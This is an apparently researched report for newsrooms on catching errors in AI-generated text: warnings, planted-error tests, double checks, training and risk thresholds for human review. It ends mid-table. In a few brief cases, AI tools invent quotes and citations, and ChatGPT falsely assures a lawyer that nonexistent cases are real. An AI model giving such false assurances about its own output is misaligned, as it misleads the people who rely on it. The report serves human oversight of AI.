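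In the last experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. So they became better at telling good advice from bad; general distrust of the chatbot would have made them reject more of both. They still followed most of the wrong advice.

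The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A newsroom could pay a bonus for accuracy, but immediate feedback is harder to give because the newsroom usually knows which items contain a mistake only if it seeded the errors itself.

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the people most eager to use AI may be the least likely to question it. An editor who wants to hire someone fluent in AI could end up with an enthusiast. Giving applicants ten summaries to check, some with planted mistakes, would test their checking more directly than asking about their experience with AI tools.

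### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

The cheapest way to make people check more carefully is to tell them that AI makes mistakes, or that they are responsible for the result. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested both messages on 93 people, most of them psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The ratings for each job contained three deliberate errors. Two applicants scored too high although they lacked an essential requirement, and one scored too low because the dashboard did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the ratings.

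Everyone read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group read that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

The warning about errors led to more checking. On the first job, people who received it opened an average of 15 detailed pages about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8 for people who received only the basic instructions. On the second job, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. Several other measures showed no significant difference. The reminder about responsibility had no significant effect on any of these measures.

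Neither message led to better choices, but participants who had read the warning rated their own decisions higher than the basic group did, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. All three groups picked more than four of the five most suitable applicants on average, so the task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement. Participants who opened more pages tended to choose better, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

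This is discouraging for newsrooms that rely on a sign-off button to make people careful. The button does record who answers for the item, but a reminder of responsibility may not make anyone open the source. Stronger accountability might work. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight-simulator research in which people checked more when they were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions. An editor who reviews a few of each checker's decisions every week and asks about them would come closer to those conditions than a legal notice does.

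### How many planted errors experts find

Scientific journals have tested expert readers more directly, using peer reviewers, the specialists who assess papers before publication. Godlee et al. took a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial on the experiment by the BMJ's editor, adds that nobody spotted more than five and that 16% spotted none.

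Godlee and the other researchers also asked some reviewers to sign their reports. Those who signed noticed 1.7 or 1.8 weaknesses on average, depending on whether they knew who had written the paper, and those who stayed anonymous noticed 1.9 to 2.1. The difference was not statistically significant. As with the student recruiters, making people answerable by name did not help them find more.

A larger trial gave 607 BMJ reviewers three papers over several months, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 29% to 33% of the major errors.

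Reviewers may have found more errors than they reported, because someone who has seen enough to reject a paper has little reason to list every fault. But this can't explain the whole result, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them noticed that the trial had assigned people to groups in a biased way, a flaw serious enough to undermine its conclusions.

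Checking a short summary against the original article is easier than peer review. Comparing a date or a quote with its source takes seconds, whereas a peer reviewer has to work out from general knowledge that a method is unsound. The AI errors most like an unsound method are omissions and lost context, where each sentence looks reasonable and the fault is in what is missing. Peer reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of a study. A desk might therefore catch nearly all invented quotes but only a third of missing qualifications, and a single detection rate would not show this difference.

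### What a second checker adds

If one checker catches 70% of mistakes, adding a second who is equally good would raise the total to 91%, provided their misses were independent. If each reader caught only 30%, as BMJ reviewers did, it would take five independent readers to catch more than 80%.

Real checkers are rarely independent, partly because some mistakes are hard for everyone. Suppose a fifth of the mistakes are impossible for any checker to spot, and each checker catches 87.5% of the rest. Each checker then catches 70% overall, but two together catch only about 79%, and adding more people could never raise the total above 80%.

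A second checker who knows that a colleague has approved the item may also look less closely. If they catch only 30% of what the first checker missed, the pair again catch 79%. Either way, the second check finds 9 more mistakes in every 100, instead of 21. The desk needs someone with different knowledge, such as a court reporter, to catch mistakes that neither checker can spot, but a checker who looks less closely because of the approval needs to see the item without it.

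If the first checker in the newsroom with 200 AI items a day catches 14 of the 20 faulty ones, six remain. A second check of all 200, at four minutes an item, would take another 800 minutes a day. An independent second checker would find about four of the six, at just over three hours of work for each one found. A second checker who trusts the first approval would find about two, at more than seven hours each.

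Hospitals have tried double-checking on a much larger scale. In 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. For most medicines, hospital policy required a second nurse to check the dose independently, without first being told the expected answer. Of the 3,563 doses under this rule, only 36 (1%) received an independent check. For 92.5%, the first nurse told the second something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug.

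These checks did not seem to reduce errors. The researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses, compared with 71 per 100 doses without a complete double-check. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

For lower-risk medicines, nurses could decide whether to ask a colleague to check. They asked for about a quarter of these doses, and there were 29 errors per 100 doses when they did, compared with 37 when they worked alone. The nurses may have asked when they had a specific doubt, which would give the colleague something to look for. But the study was observational, so other differences between the doses could explain some of the gap. Independent checks were too rare to tell whether they work. In a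 separate simulation with planted errors, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who were required to double-check found the errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who were not. This suggests that requiring a double-check helps, but most of the pairs required to do one still missed the errors.

Working as a team does not guarantee a better check. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which crews were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

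At Bergens Tidende, the editor normally reads a summary after the reporter has approved it. This is closer to the usual practice at the Sydney hospital than to the policy. A newsroom could make the second check more independent by hiding the reporter's decision until the editor has made their own. It could also have the reporter compare each sentence of the summary with the article, while the editor reads the article and writes down the two or three points a summary must include before opening the draft. The editor would be looking for omissions, which the reporter's comparison can't reveal. This would take longer than the minute or two that editors at Bergens Tidende spend now, so it would make most sense for court stories and others where a mistake could do serious harm.

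### How published errors got past a check

Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI journalism mistakes* that The New York Times published a quote from Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, that was actually an AI-generated summary of his views. Because the summary reflected his views, an editor who asked only whether the quote sounded right would have passed it. Comparing it with a recording or transcript would have exposed the error, so either nobody made that comparison or someone mistook the AI's text for the transcript.

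In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quote from a court judgment. Both the firm and the department that commissioned it could have looked up the references before publication, but an academic at the University of Sydney noticed the problem afterward, because the report credited a colleague with a book the academic had never heard of. A checker who didn't know the colleague's work would have had to search for every title.

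In the 2023 court case Mata v. Avianca, two checks missed that several cases cited in a legal filing did not exist. A New York lawyer had used ChatGPT for legal research, asked it whether the cases it found were real, and accepted its assurance that they were. A colleague then read the filing for flow and grammar and signed it without looking up any of the cases. The signature made someone responsible for the filing but gave no evidence that it was accurate. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

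In an early example from publishing, the technology news site CNET said that human editors had reviewed and fact-checked the personal finance articles it produced with an AI tool. After outsiders pointed out mistakes in January 2023, CNET rechecked 77 of the articles and corrected 41. One had stated that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. An editor who read for style and didn't do the sum could easily miss this error, because the sentence reads smoothly and $10,300 would be the correct balance.

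In each case, somebody could have caught the error with a specific action, such as playing a recording, searching for a title or doing a calculation. Careful reading was not enough, because the errors fitted in with the surrounding text. The Washington Post's AI podcasts were a different sort of failure, because the paper launched them even though staff knew about the errors.

Checks unrelated to the text can also work. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by an author who did not exist, and became suspicious only when an invoice arrived in a different name. Tobitt points out that Wired had caught a supposed freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way. The person behind a convincing AI-written article still has to get paid, so for outside contributions, a video call or a check of bank details might reveal more than another reading.

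A list of failures can't show how often checks work. Tobitt notes that commissioning editors sometimes catch fake journalists before publication, and such successes rarely make the news. The list also leaves out published errors that nobody has noticed. Even the known errors are hard to judge without the total number of items published, since four errors in 100 AI items would be a much worse record than four in 100,000. Famous failures are good training examples, but to measure its own detection rate, a newsroom has to plant errors and count how many its checkers catch.

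### What training has achieved

The BMJ trial tested training as well as error detection. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*) randomly assigned reviewers to three groups. After everyone had been asked to review the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received take-home exercises, and the third had no training. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to assess a clinical trial. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

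| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Exercises at home | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found roughly one more error than the others, which raised their detection rate from about 24% to between 33% and 35%. On the third, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how well reviewers had done at the start. The trained groups found slightly more errors than they had on the second paper, but the gap narrowed because the untrained group improved by more. Reviewing two flawed papers may have served as training, or the errors in the third paper may have been easier to find.

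The exercises worked at least as well as the workshop and were presumably much cheaper to provide. However, more people dropped out of the home group, and those who stayed may have been more motivated. Across the trial, reviewers who dropped out had found fewer errors in the first paper than those who stayed. Of the workshop attendees who answered a questionnaire, 81% expected their reviews to improve, so satisfaction with a course is weak evidence that it helps people find errors.

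Other attempts to train reviewers have done no better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of the research, combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although results varied widely between trials. The trials included mentoring by senior reviewers and feedback from editors, but the feedback was only a copy of the editor's rating of the review. Reviewers can't learn from a rating which errors they missed, so these trials are a poor guide to what more specific feedback could do.

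Training people to use AI does not make them immune to its mistakes either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants looked at ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

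Doctors who received only sound advice chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed advice. Both figures are averages over six patients, and the second group received flawed advice on only three of them. If the whole difference arose from those three, the flawed advice lowered accuracy on them by about 29 percentage points.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result can't show whether it helped. It does show that a newsroom shouldn't treat a certificate in AI literacy, even one that took 20 hours of training, as proof that someone can catch AI errors. To find out whether a course works, a newsroom could train half its checkers, test all of them on the same planted errors, and then train the rest.

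### Practising on seeded errors

Training seems more promising when people experience the machine's mistakes themselves. In studies of industrial process control that Kupfer and colleagues cite, participants who saw the support system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest deliberately programming errors into AI systems and pointing them out to users who miss them. They did not test this, but it would give checkers the kind of immediate feedback that some of Shaw and Nave's participants received.

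Airport security has long used a similar method. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns straight away whether they caught it. This shows that an organisation can seed errors during normal work. It is weaker evidence that seeding errors would help people check text better, because recognising the shape of a gun is a different skill from noticing that a sentence is missing a qualification.

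Seeded errors also make mistakes less rare, which could help checkers stay alert. Suppose a newsroom has 200 AI items a day and two of them, or 1%, are faulty. If technologists add ten items with seeded errors, 12 of the 210 are faulty, or nearly 6%. At four minutes an item, checking the added items takes 40 minutes a day, and someone also has to prepare the errors. The publishing system must block every seeded item automatically, because publishing a seeded error would be worse than most of the mistakes the exercise is meant to prevent.

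Seeded errors need to resemble those the tool makes. In the BMJ trial, some reviewers looked up the papers, realised the errors were deliberate and searched harder. If seeded errors are similarly easy to recognise, checkers may learn to find them and still miss real ones, and the desk's measured detection rate will be too high. The best source of seeded errors is the desk's record of past mistakes, with the names and dates changed. Checkers should know that the newsroom uses seeded errors, so that they don't feel tricked, but not which items contain them.

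A checker who sees two seeded errors a day will see 40 in 20 working days. If they catch 28, their measured detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. That is too imprecise for ranking checkers after a month, and ranking them might also encourage them to flag everything.

### What to put in a training programme

On this evidence, most of a training programme should be practice with feedback. A new checker could start with 30 items from the newsroom's own AI tools, about a third of them faulty, and find out after each one whether their decision was right. This would take two hours at four minutes per item. The sound items matter as much as the faulty ones, because a checker who "corrects" accurate sentences also does harm. The BMJ trial could not measure whether training makes reviewers reject sound work, since every paper in it deserved rejection.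 Trained reviewers recommended rejection more often, but that could reflect better judgement or more suspicion.

Each type of error needs its own method. For quotes, the checker searches the source for the exact words. For numbers, they find the figure in the article and redo any calculation. For wrong attribution, they find out who is speaking in the original passage. To catch omissions, they read the article and note its main points before opening the summary. Reading the article first should also reduce automation bias, because the checker forms a view before seeing the AI's output. A short talk on how AI fails can introduce the exercises, and Kupfer's experiment suggests it would make people check more. Medical educators have piloted this combination. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a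 web application with a built-in chatbot.

Practice should continue after the first session. The BMJ trial found a clear benefit after two to three months but not at the next test, so a refresher every three months is a reasonable guess. Planting a few errors in the daily queue could give checkers the same practice continuously. The refresher should also cover any new model, because checkers who have learned where the old one fails may look in the wrong places.

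Screen design can support the same habits. Wharton Executive Education recommends tools that show when an AI is uncertain or ask users to pause and verify an answer before accepting it. Shaw and Nave's experiments did not test these features, and people can click through a prompt without checking, just as they can ignore a citation. Automatically opening the source passage beside each quote might work better, because the checker would not have to decide to look.

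No study has shown how much such a programme would help people who check AI text. In the BMJ trial, the exercises at home raised detection by about 11 percentage points in the short term. Suppose seeded errors raised a desk's detection rate from 70% to 80%. With 20 faulty items a day, checkers would catch two more. This would take 40 minutes of extra checking, plus the time to prepare the errors. A second checker who trusted the first one's approval would also catch about two more, but would need 800 minutes.

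## When an item should go to a person, or to someone more senior

Checking everything twice takes so long that it makes more sense to save second checks for the items that need them. A newsroom that can't read everything even once has to choose which items get a first check in the same way. An escalation threshold is the rule or score that determines when an item must go to a person, or to someone more senior. A rule covers everything of a certain kind, such as every court story. A score is software's estimate of how likely an item is to be wrong.

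### Thresholds set by rule

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, bases its AI rules mainly on the type of use. As of July 2026, its journalists could use AI for early-stage research, translation, transcription, summaries, headlines, search optimisation, grammar and spelling, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). AI could not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement. A journalist had to review all AI output, even for low-risk uses.

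AP has allowed more uses of AI over time but kept its journalists in charge. In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett wrote in August 2023 that AP journalists were accountable for the accuracy and fairness of what AP shared. About a year later, AP began experimenting with AI translations of its English stories into Spanish. According to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*, a member of AP's Spanish-language translation staff would edit each translation before it went to customers. Specifying who does the check is useful because the editor who knows the English story best may not read Spanish.

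Some AI tools, such as chatbots that answer readers' questions, have to reply within seconds, which leaves no time for a check. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) therefore allows such replies to appear without prior human review. The newsroom promises to build in safeguards, train the tool on verified material and have its editorial team monitor it regularly. Because people then check the tool and only a sample of its answers, some readers will see a mistake before any editor does.

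The BBC also restricts AI by type of use. Under its guidance, generative AI should not directly create news, current affairs or factual content. In an interview published by the EBU (2025), the BBC called this approach conservative but saw value in specific uses such as summaries and reformatting. Exemptions for news go through a BBC piloting process.

At the BBC, novelty and legal risk determine when a decision goes to someone more senior. The BBC's *Section 3*, the accuracy chapter of its Editorial Guidelines, makes a senior editorial figure accountable for deploying any AI and for its continuing use. At an independent production company, this is the senior editorial figure responsible for compliance. The BBC's *Draft Editorial Guidelines* (2024) set out who would decide on legal and other risks, and the last two rows of the table come from that draft. The BBC published the final guidelines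 in June 2025 and brought them into effect that September, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

| Question | Who decides | Who advises |
|---|---|---|
| Should we deploy this AI tool, or keep using it? | A senior editorial figure | Editorial Policy, which may consult the AI Risk Advisory Group |
| Should we publish something that is legally safe but could damage the BBC's reputation? | Editorial management | Lawyers |
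| Should we do something that seems inconsistent with the guidelines? | The Divisional Director, who must agree | The Director of Editorial Policy and Standards |

The AI rule covers tools, and the other two cover content, regardless of how staff produced it. An ordinary summary from an approved tool triggers none of the three, so the journalist and editor handling it have to recognise when it needs to go to someone more senior.

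Any rule that relies on a checker's sense of risk can miss errors, because a summary that has lost a qualification can look ordinary. A rule based on something visible is more dependable. For example, if every summary containing "convicted" must go to an editor who knows court reporting, the publishing system can apply the rule automatically. But it will also send that editor some harmless film reviews, and it will miss "found guilty" until someone adds the phrase.

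### Thresholds set by score

Rules treat every court summary alike, although some are much riskier than others. If software can estimate the chance that an item contains a serious error, a newsroom can compare the expected benefit of a check with its cost. A check is worth making when:

chance of serious error × detection rate × cost of publishing the error > cost of the check

Suppose publishing a serious error costs 500 times as much as a check, and checkers catch 80% of serious errors. A person should then read any item with more than a 1 in 400 chance of a serious error, since 1 ÷ (0.8 × 500) is 0.25%. If a check takes four minutes, avoiding one serious error is worth 2,000 minutes of checking, or about 33 hours.

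The cut-off depends heavily on the type of error. The costs in this table are assumptions:

| Type of error | Cost, in checks | Cut-off at 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy sentence | 5 | 25% |
| Wrong date in a minor story | 50 | 2.5% |
| Serious factual error | 500 | 0.25% |
| False report of a conviction | 5,000 | 0.025% |

One item can contain several types of error, so a newsroom should add up the expected benefit of catching each one. A score is no longer useful for the error in the last row, because few newsrooms could tell an item with a 0.02% chance of error from one with a 0.03% chance. When an error is that serious, a rule that sends every such item to a person is simpler and safer.

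The same formula applies to a second check by someone more senior, counting only the errors the first checker missed. Suppose 2% of items contain a serious error and the first checker catches 80% of them, leaving serious errors in 0.4% of items. A senior editor's check costs three times as much as an ordinary one and would catch half of the remaining errors. If an error costs as much as 500 ordinary checks, the expected benefit of the senior check is 0.004 × 0.5 × 500, or the cost of one ordinary check. That is less than the senior check costs, so the item should not go to the senior editor. If an error costs as much as 5,000 ordinary checks, the benefit is equal to the cost of ten, and the item should go to the senior editor.

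### Where the costs and scores come from

A newsroom can estimate the staff time a correction takes, and perhaps the legal bill for a libel claim. But there is no market price for the harm to someone it wrongly calls a criminal, or for a reader's lost trust. Much of that harm falls on people outside the newsroom, who have no say in the threshold. Two careful editors could easily differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of the harm, which would change the threshold by the same factor.

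Banks have the same difficulty even though fraud losses are in money. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) needed to know how much worse it is to accept a fraudulent account application than to reject an honest one. They derived a ratio from a target used with their data, which was to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly flagging 5% of honest applications. This implied that a missed fraud was about 17.5 times as bad as a false alarm. They repeated their tests with ratios five times higher and five times lower, and found that the ratio could change how well methods compared.

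An editor can also work backwards from current practice to the values it implies. If a newsroom reads every court summary although only one in 1,000 contains a serious error, and its checkers catch 80% of those errors, it does an average of 1,250 checks for each one it catches. It is acting as if catching a serious error is worth at least that many checks. Editors who think that figure is absurdly high should have fewer summaries read, and those who think it is low may want to add a second check. Domain editors and ethics staff should set these values, because they are judgments about harm. Technologists can show how the cut-off changes if the values are halved or doubled.

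Technologists also have to make sure the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the items with a score of 1% are wrong. A score can rank items well without being calibrated. The AI scores for Pali translations put most major errors near the top of the list, but a translation that scored 40 out of 100 did not have a 60% chance of a major error. To turn scores into probabilities, people have to check a sample of items at each score level and count the mistakes.

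That takes a lot of checking when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.25%, a desk has to read 4,000 items to expect ten errors. Alves and colleagues found that their fraud classifier's scores differed from the true rates by 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points on average. Their data was weighted by the cost of errors, so the figures would not apply directly to a newsroom. But even a one-point error in a score would be four times a cut-off of 0.25%.

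Scores can also become less reliable without anyone noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested the model and found an area under the curve of 0.63, which means it scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Staff had not noticed during routine use that its calibration had declined.

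### When more checking means more errors

The formula treats each check separately, but a long run of checks may tire the checker, and tired people can miss more. Suppose a checker faces 100 items. Twenty are risky, with a 10% error rate, and the other 80 have an error rate of 0.5%. That makes 2.4 expected errors, of which 2 are in the risky group. The detection rates below are assumptions:

| What the checker reads | Errors published from the 20 risky items | Errors published from the other 80 | Total |
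|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, catching 50% throughout | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only the risky 20, catching 90% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The risky 20 first, catching 90%, then the other 80, catching 40% | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Reading only the risky items halves the number of published errors, to 0.6. Reading everything in a mixed order would do better only if the checker caught more than 75% of errors throughout, because missing 25% of the 2.4 errors would also leave 0.6.

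Checking the 80 safer items lets more errors through overall. It catches 0.2 errors among those items, but it lowers detection on the risky items from 90% to 50%, which lets through another 0.8. The formula alone would have given the wrong answer because it leaves out this loss. At 50% detection, and if preventing one error is worth 500 checks, the cut-off is 0.4%, so the safer items seem worth checking. A newsroom has to subtract the errors it newly misses from the errors the extra checks catch.

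The third plan results in the fewest published errors because the checker reads the risky items first, while fresh. The average detection rate across the 100 items is still 50%, the same as in the first plan. The other 80 checks catch 0.16 errors, or one for every 500 checks, so they are barely worth doing. Sorting the queue by risk therefore matters more here than deciding whether to check the safer items, and it takes almost no extra work if the newsroom already has risk scores. However, sorting delays the safer items, which could be a problem for breaking news.

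### Research on passing decisions to people

Computer scientists study a similar problem called learning to defer, in which software assigns each case to an AI model or a person. Most methods treat the person as equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for fatigue by basing each decision on both the case and how many cases the person has already handled in the session. It learns by trial and error which cases to pass to the person, while keeping their share of the work within set limits.

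Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including colon tissue and photographs that people had labelled by emotion. They simulated the human reviewers, whose accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up, then fell along an S-shaped curve as they handled more images. The researchers measured accuracy across the whole range from leaving every image to the AI to giving every image to the person. On this measure, which has a maximum of 100, FALCON beat the best of four other methods by 0.9 to 3.0 points, depending on the image set.

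FALCON's advantage was larger when people tired faster. On a set with 100 kinds of object, where every method had trained on the same fatigue pattern, it led by 0.8 points when people stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. When people stayed accurate, sharing the work between them and the AI did no better than relying on only one of the two. People were right more than 80% of the time and the AI about 65%, so there was little reason to give the AI any items except to save effort.

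Zhang and colleagues also simulated a decline measured in real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did best, but the simulated checkers were as likely to make a mistake on an easy image as on a hard one, tired equally with every image, and never recovered during a session. Real checkers find some errors much harder than others and can take a break, so a newsroom can't expect the same gains.

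The cut-off for checking an item should still depend on how well the checker is working. If preventing one published error is worth 500 checks, an item is worth checking when its chance of containing an error is above 0.22% for a checker who catches 90% of errors, or above 0.4% for one who catches 50%. Checkers should therefore read fewer low-risk items late in a shift, when they are tired and catch fewer errors. FALCON eventually leaves even hard cases to the AI, because its only alternative is to give them to an exhausted person. A newsroom can instead give a risky item to a fresher colleague or hold it until morning.

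Alves and colleagues studied how to divide cases when each person can handle only so many. In their simulation, nine fraud analysts and an AI classifier split the work of reviewing alerts about suspicious bank-account applications. Their method, DeCCaF, first estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each alert correctly. It then assigns a whole batch at once to get the best total result without exceeding anyone's limit. Assigning alerts one at a time to the best available analyst could fill that analyst's day with cases that others would have got right.

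DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and did significantly better than the main rival method in five of six scenarios. It did no better than assigning alerts at random in the sixth, where the system raised fewer alerts and a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm. Its estimates of which analyst decisions would be correct were worse than guessing in both scenarios with that cost ratio.

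For a verification desk, the equivalent would be to save the court reporter's time for court summaries that nobody else can check properly. An editor can do that with a simple rule, but a model like DeCCaF would need far more data than most desks have. Alves and colleagues used 2,900 past decisions for each analyst and knew whether each one was right. Three checkers who share 200 items a day would need about 43 working days to make that many decisions each, and someone would then have to establish which decisions were correct.

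### A field-tested threshold in breast screening

Both of those studies used simulated people, but the MASAI trial in Sweden tested a threshold on real radiologists and patients. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram in the country's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the other group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

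In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas in the images.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
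| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sánchez reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. If standard screening takes exactly two readings per woman, the AI group averaged about 1.1, so nearly nine in ten examinations had only one reader.

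The most important result is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman has been screened and cleared, before her next screening or within two years. They are the nearest equivalent to a published error discovered later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to show that AI support would not increase the rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its goal but did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm.

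The trial has two limits as evidence for newsrooms. First, the AI helped radiologists find suspicious areas as well as scoring examinations, so that help may explain the extra cancers found, while the score threshold may explain the work saved. Second, the score determined only whether one or two radiologists read each examination. According to AJMC (2026), the lead author, Jessie Gommers, thinks the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, but at least one radiologist must still read every examination. MASAI therefore supports using a score to decide which summaries need a second checker, but it is not evidence that a newsroom can publish low-scoring summaries unread.

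Other screening studies have tried different thresholds. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a partly autonomous approach that cut workload by 62.1% for standard digital mammograms. It found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the share of women recalled for more tests rose by 1.3%. The researchers wanted further study of the legal and safety questions raised by leaving low-risk examinations unread.

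In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the examination went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A newsroom could similarly send a summary to a senior editor when the checker has approved it but software gives it a high risk score. The checker should not see the score first, so that the two judgments stay independent.

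No comparable trial appears to exist in publishing. Finding out which AI items were wrong would be harder than collecting enough of them. A newsroom with 200 AI items a day would produce about 120,000 in the time MASAI took to enrol its participants. But while a missed cancer usually causes symptoms and reaches a doctor, nobody may ever notice a missing qualification in a summary. Newsrooms also disagree about what counts as a serious error, and they change their AI models often, so a result could be out of date before anyone published it.

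A newsroom could run a smaller trial by randomly assigning AI items to its usual checks or to a threshold, then having people who don't know which group an item belongs to reread a sample of what it published. They would have to reread about 2,300 items from each group to tell a published error rate of 2% from one of 1%, which would take just over 300 hours in total at four minutes an item. Several newsrooms that use the same tool, as Schibsted's do, could share the work.

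### Revising thresholds after misses and false alarms

After a serious error reaches readers, sending more items to a person helps only if the threshold let the faulty item through unread. If a checker read the item and missed the error, lowering the threshold would give that checker more to read and might make things worse. If someone ignored a rule, the newsroom needs to find out why. The desk should record each item's score, the rule that applied and who read it so that it can tell these cases apart.

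Some misses will occur even when the threshold is right. If 1,000 unread items each have a 0.25% chance of a serious error, the newsroom should expect two or three serious errors. Six or more would occur only about 4% of the time, so that many would be a good reason to suspect the scores. But these figures include errors that nobody reports, so the newsroom has to audit a random sample of unread items as well as wait for complaints.

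A single missed error can still justify a change if it is of a new kind or a kind the newsroom had underrated. An editor could immediately start sending every similar item to a person, then review that rule after a month. Without a review date, emergency rules are likely to accumulate until checkers spend most of their time on old problems.

False alarms are sound items that the threshold sent to a person. With a threshold of 0.25%, 399 out of 400 items just above it will be sound, so a high number of false alarms doesn't prove that the threshold is too strict. But false alarms take up time, and checkers who almost never find an error may start to skim. Before raising the threshold, the desk should make sure that the items it would stop reading are safe. It would have to check about 1,200 of them without finding a serious error to be 95% confident that their rate of serious errors is below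 0.25%. For a rule that flags only a few items a week, this could take years, so the editor will have to rely on judgement.

A new model or scoring tool requires a new test even if nothing has gone wrong. When researchers ran two versions of a mammography AI on the same Norwegian screening data, the newer one gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) with a score of 10 hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. A clinic that kept its cut-off at 10 after the update would therefore send a different set of women's mammograms to two readers. A newsroom should run the old and new versions on the same items and have someone read those that only one version would send to a person.

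Thresholds can also make comparisons between checkers unfair. If the hardest items always go to the best checker, that person may seem less accurate than colleagues with easier work. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving everyone a random selection of cases. This allows a fair comparison and shows how checkers' performance has changed, which the desk can use when it next sets the threshold.

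## Who can stop publication, and who answers for it

Sending a doubtful item to someone more senior helps only if that person can stop it. Publishers often call this keeping people in control of AI. Control consists of at least five powers, and a person may hold one without the others: adopting a tool, setting the threshold at which its output goes to a person, approving each item, withdrawing the tool if it works badly, and issuing a correction when an error reaches readers. The table shows, in simplified form, who holds each power in three arrangements.

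| Power | Editors run the tool | A central team oversees it | A product team runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
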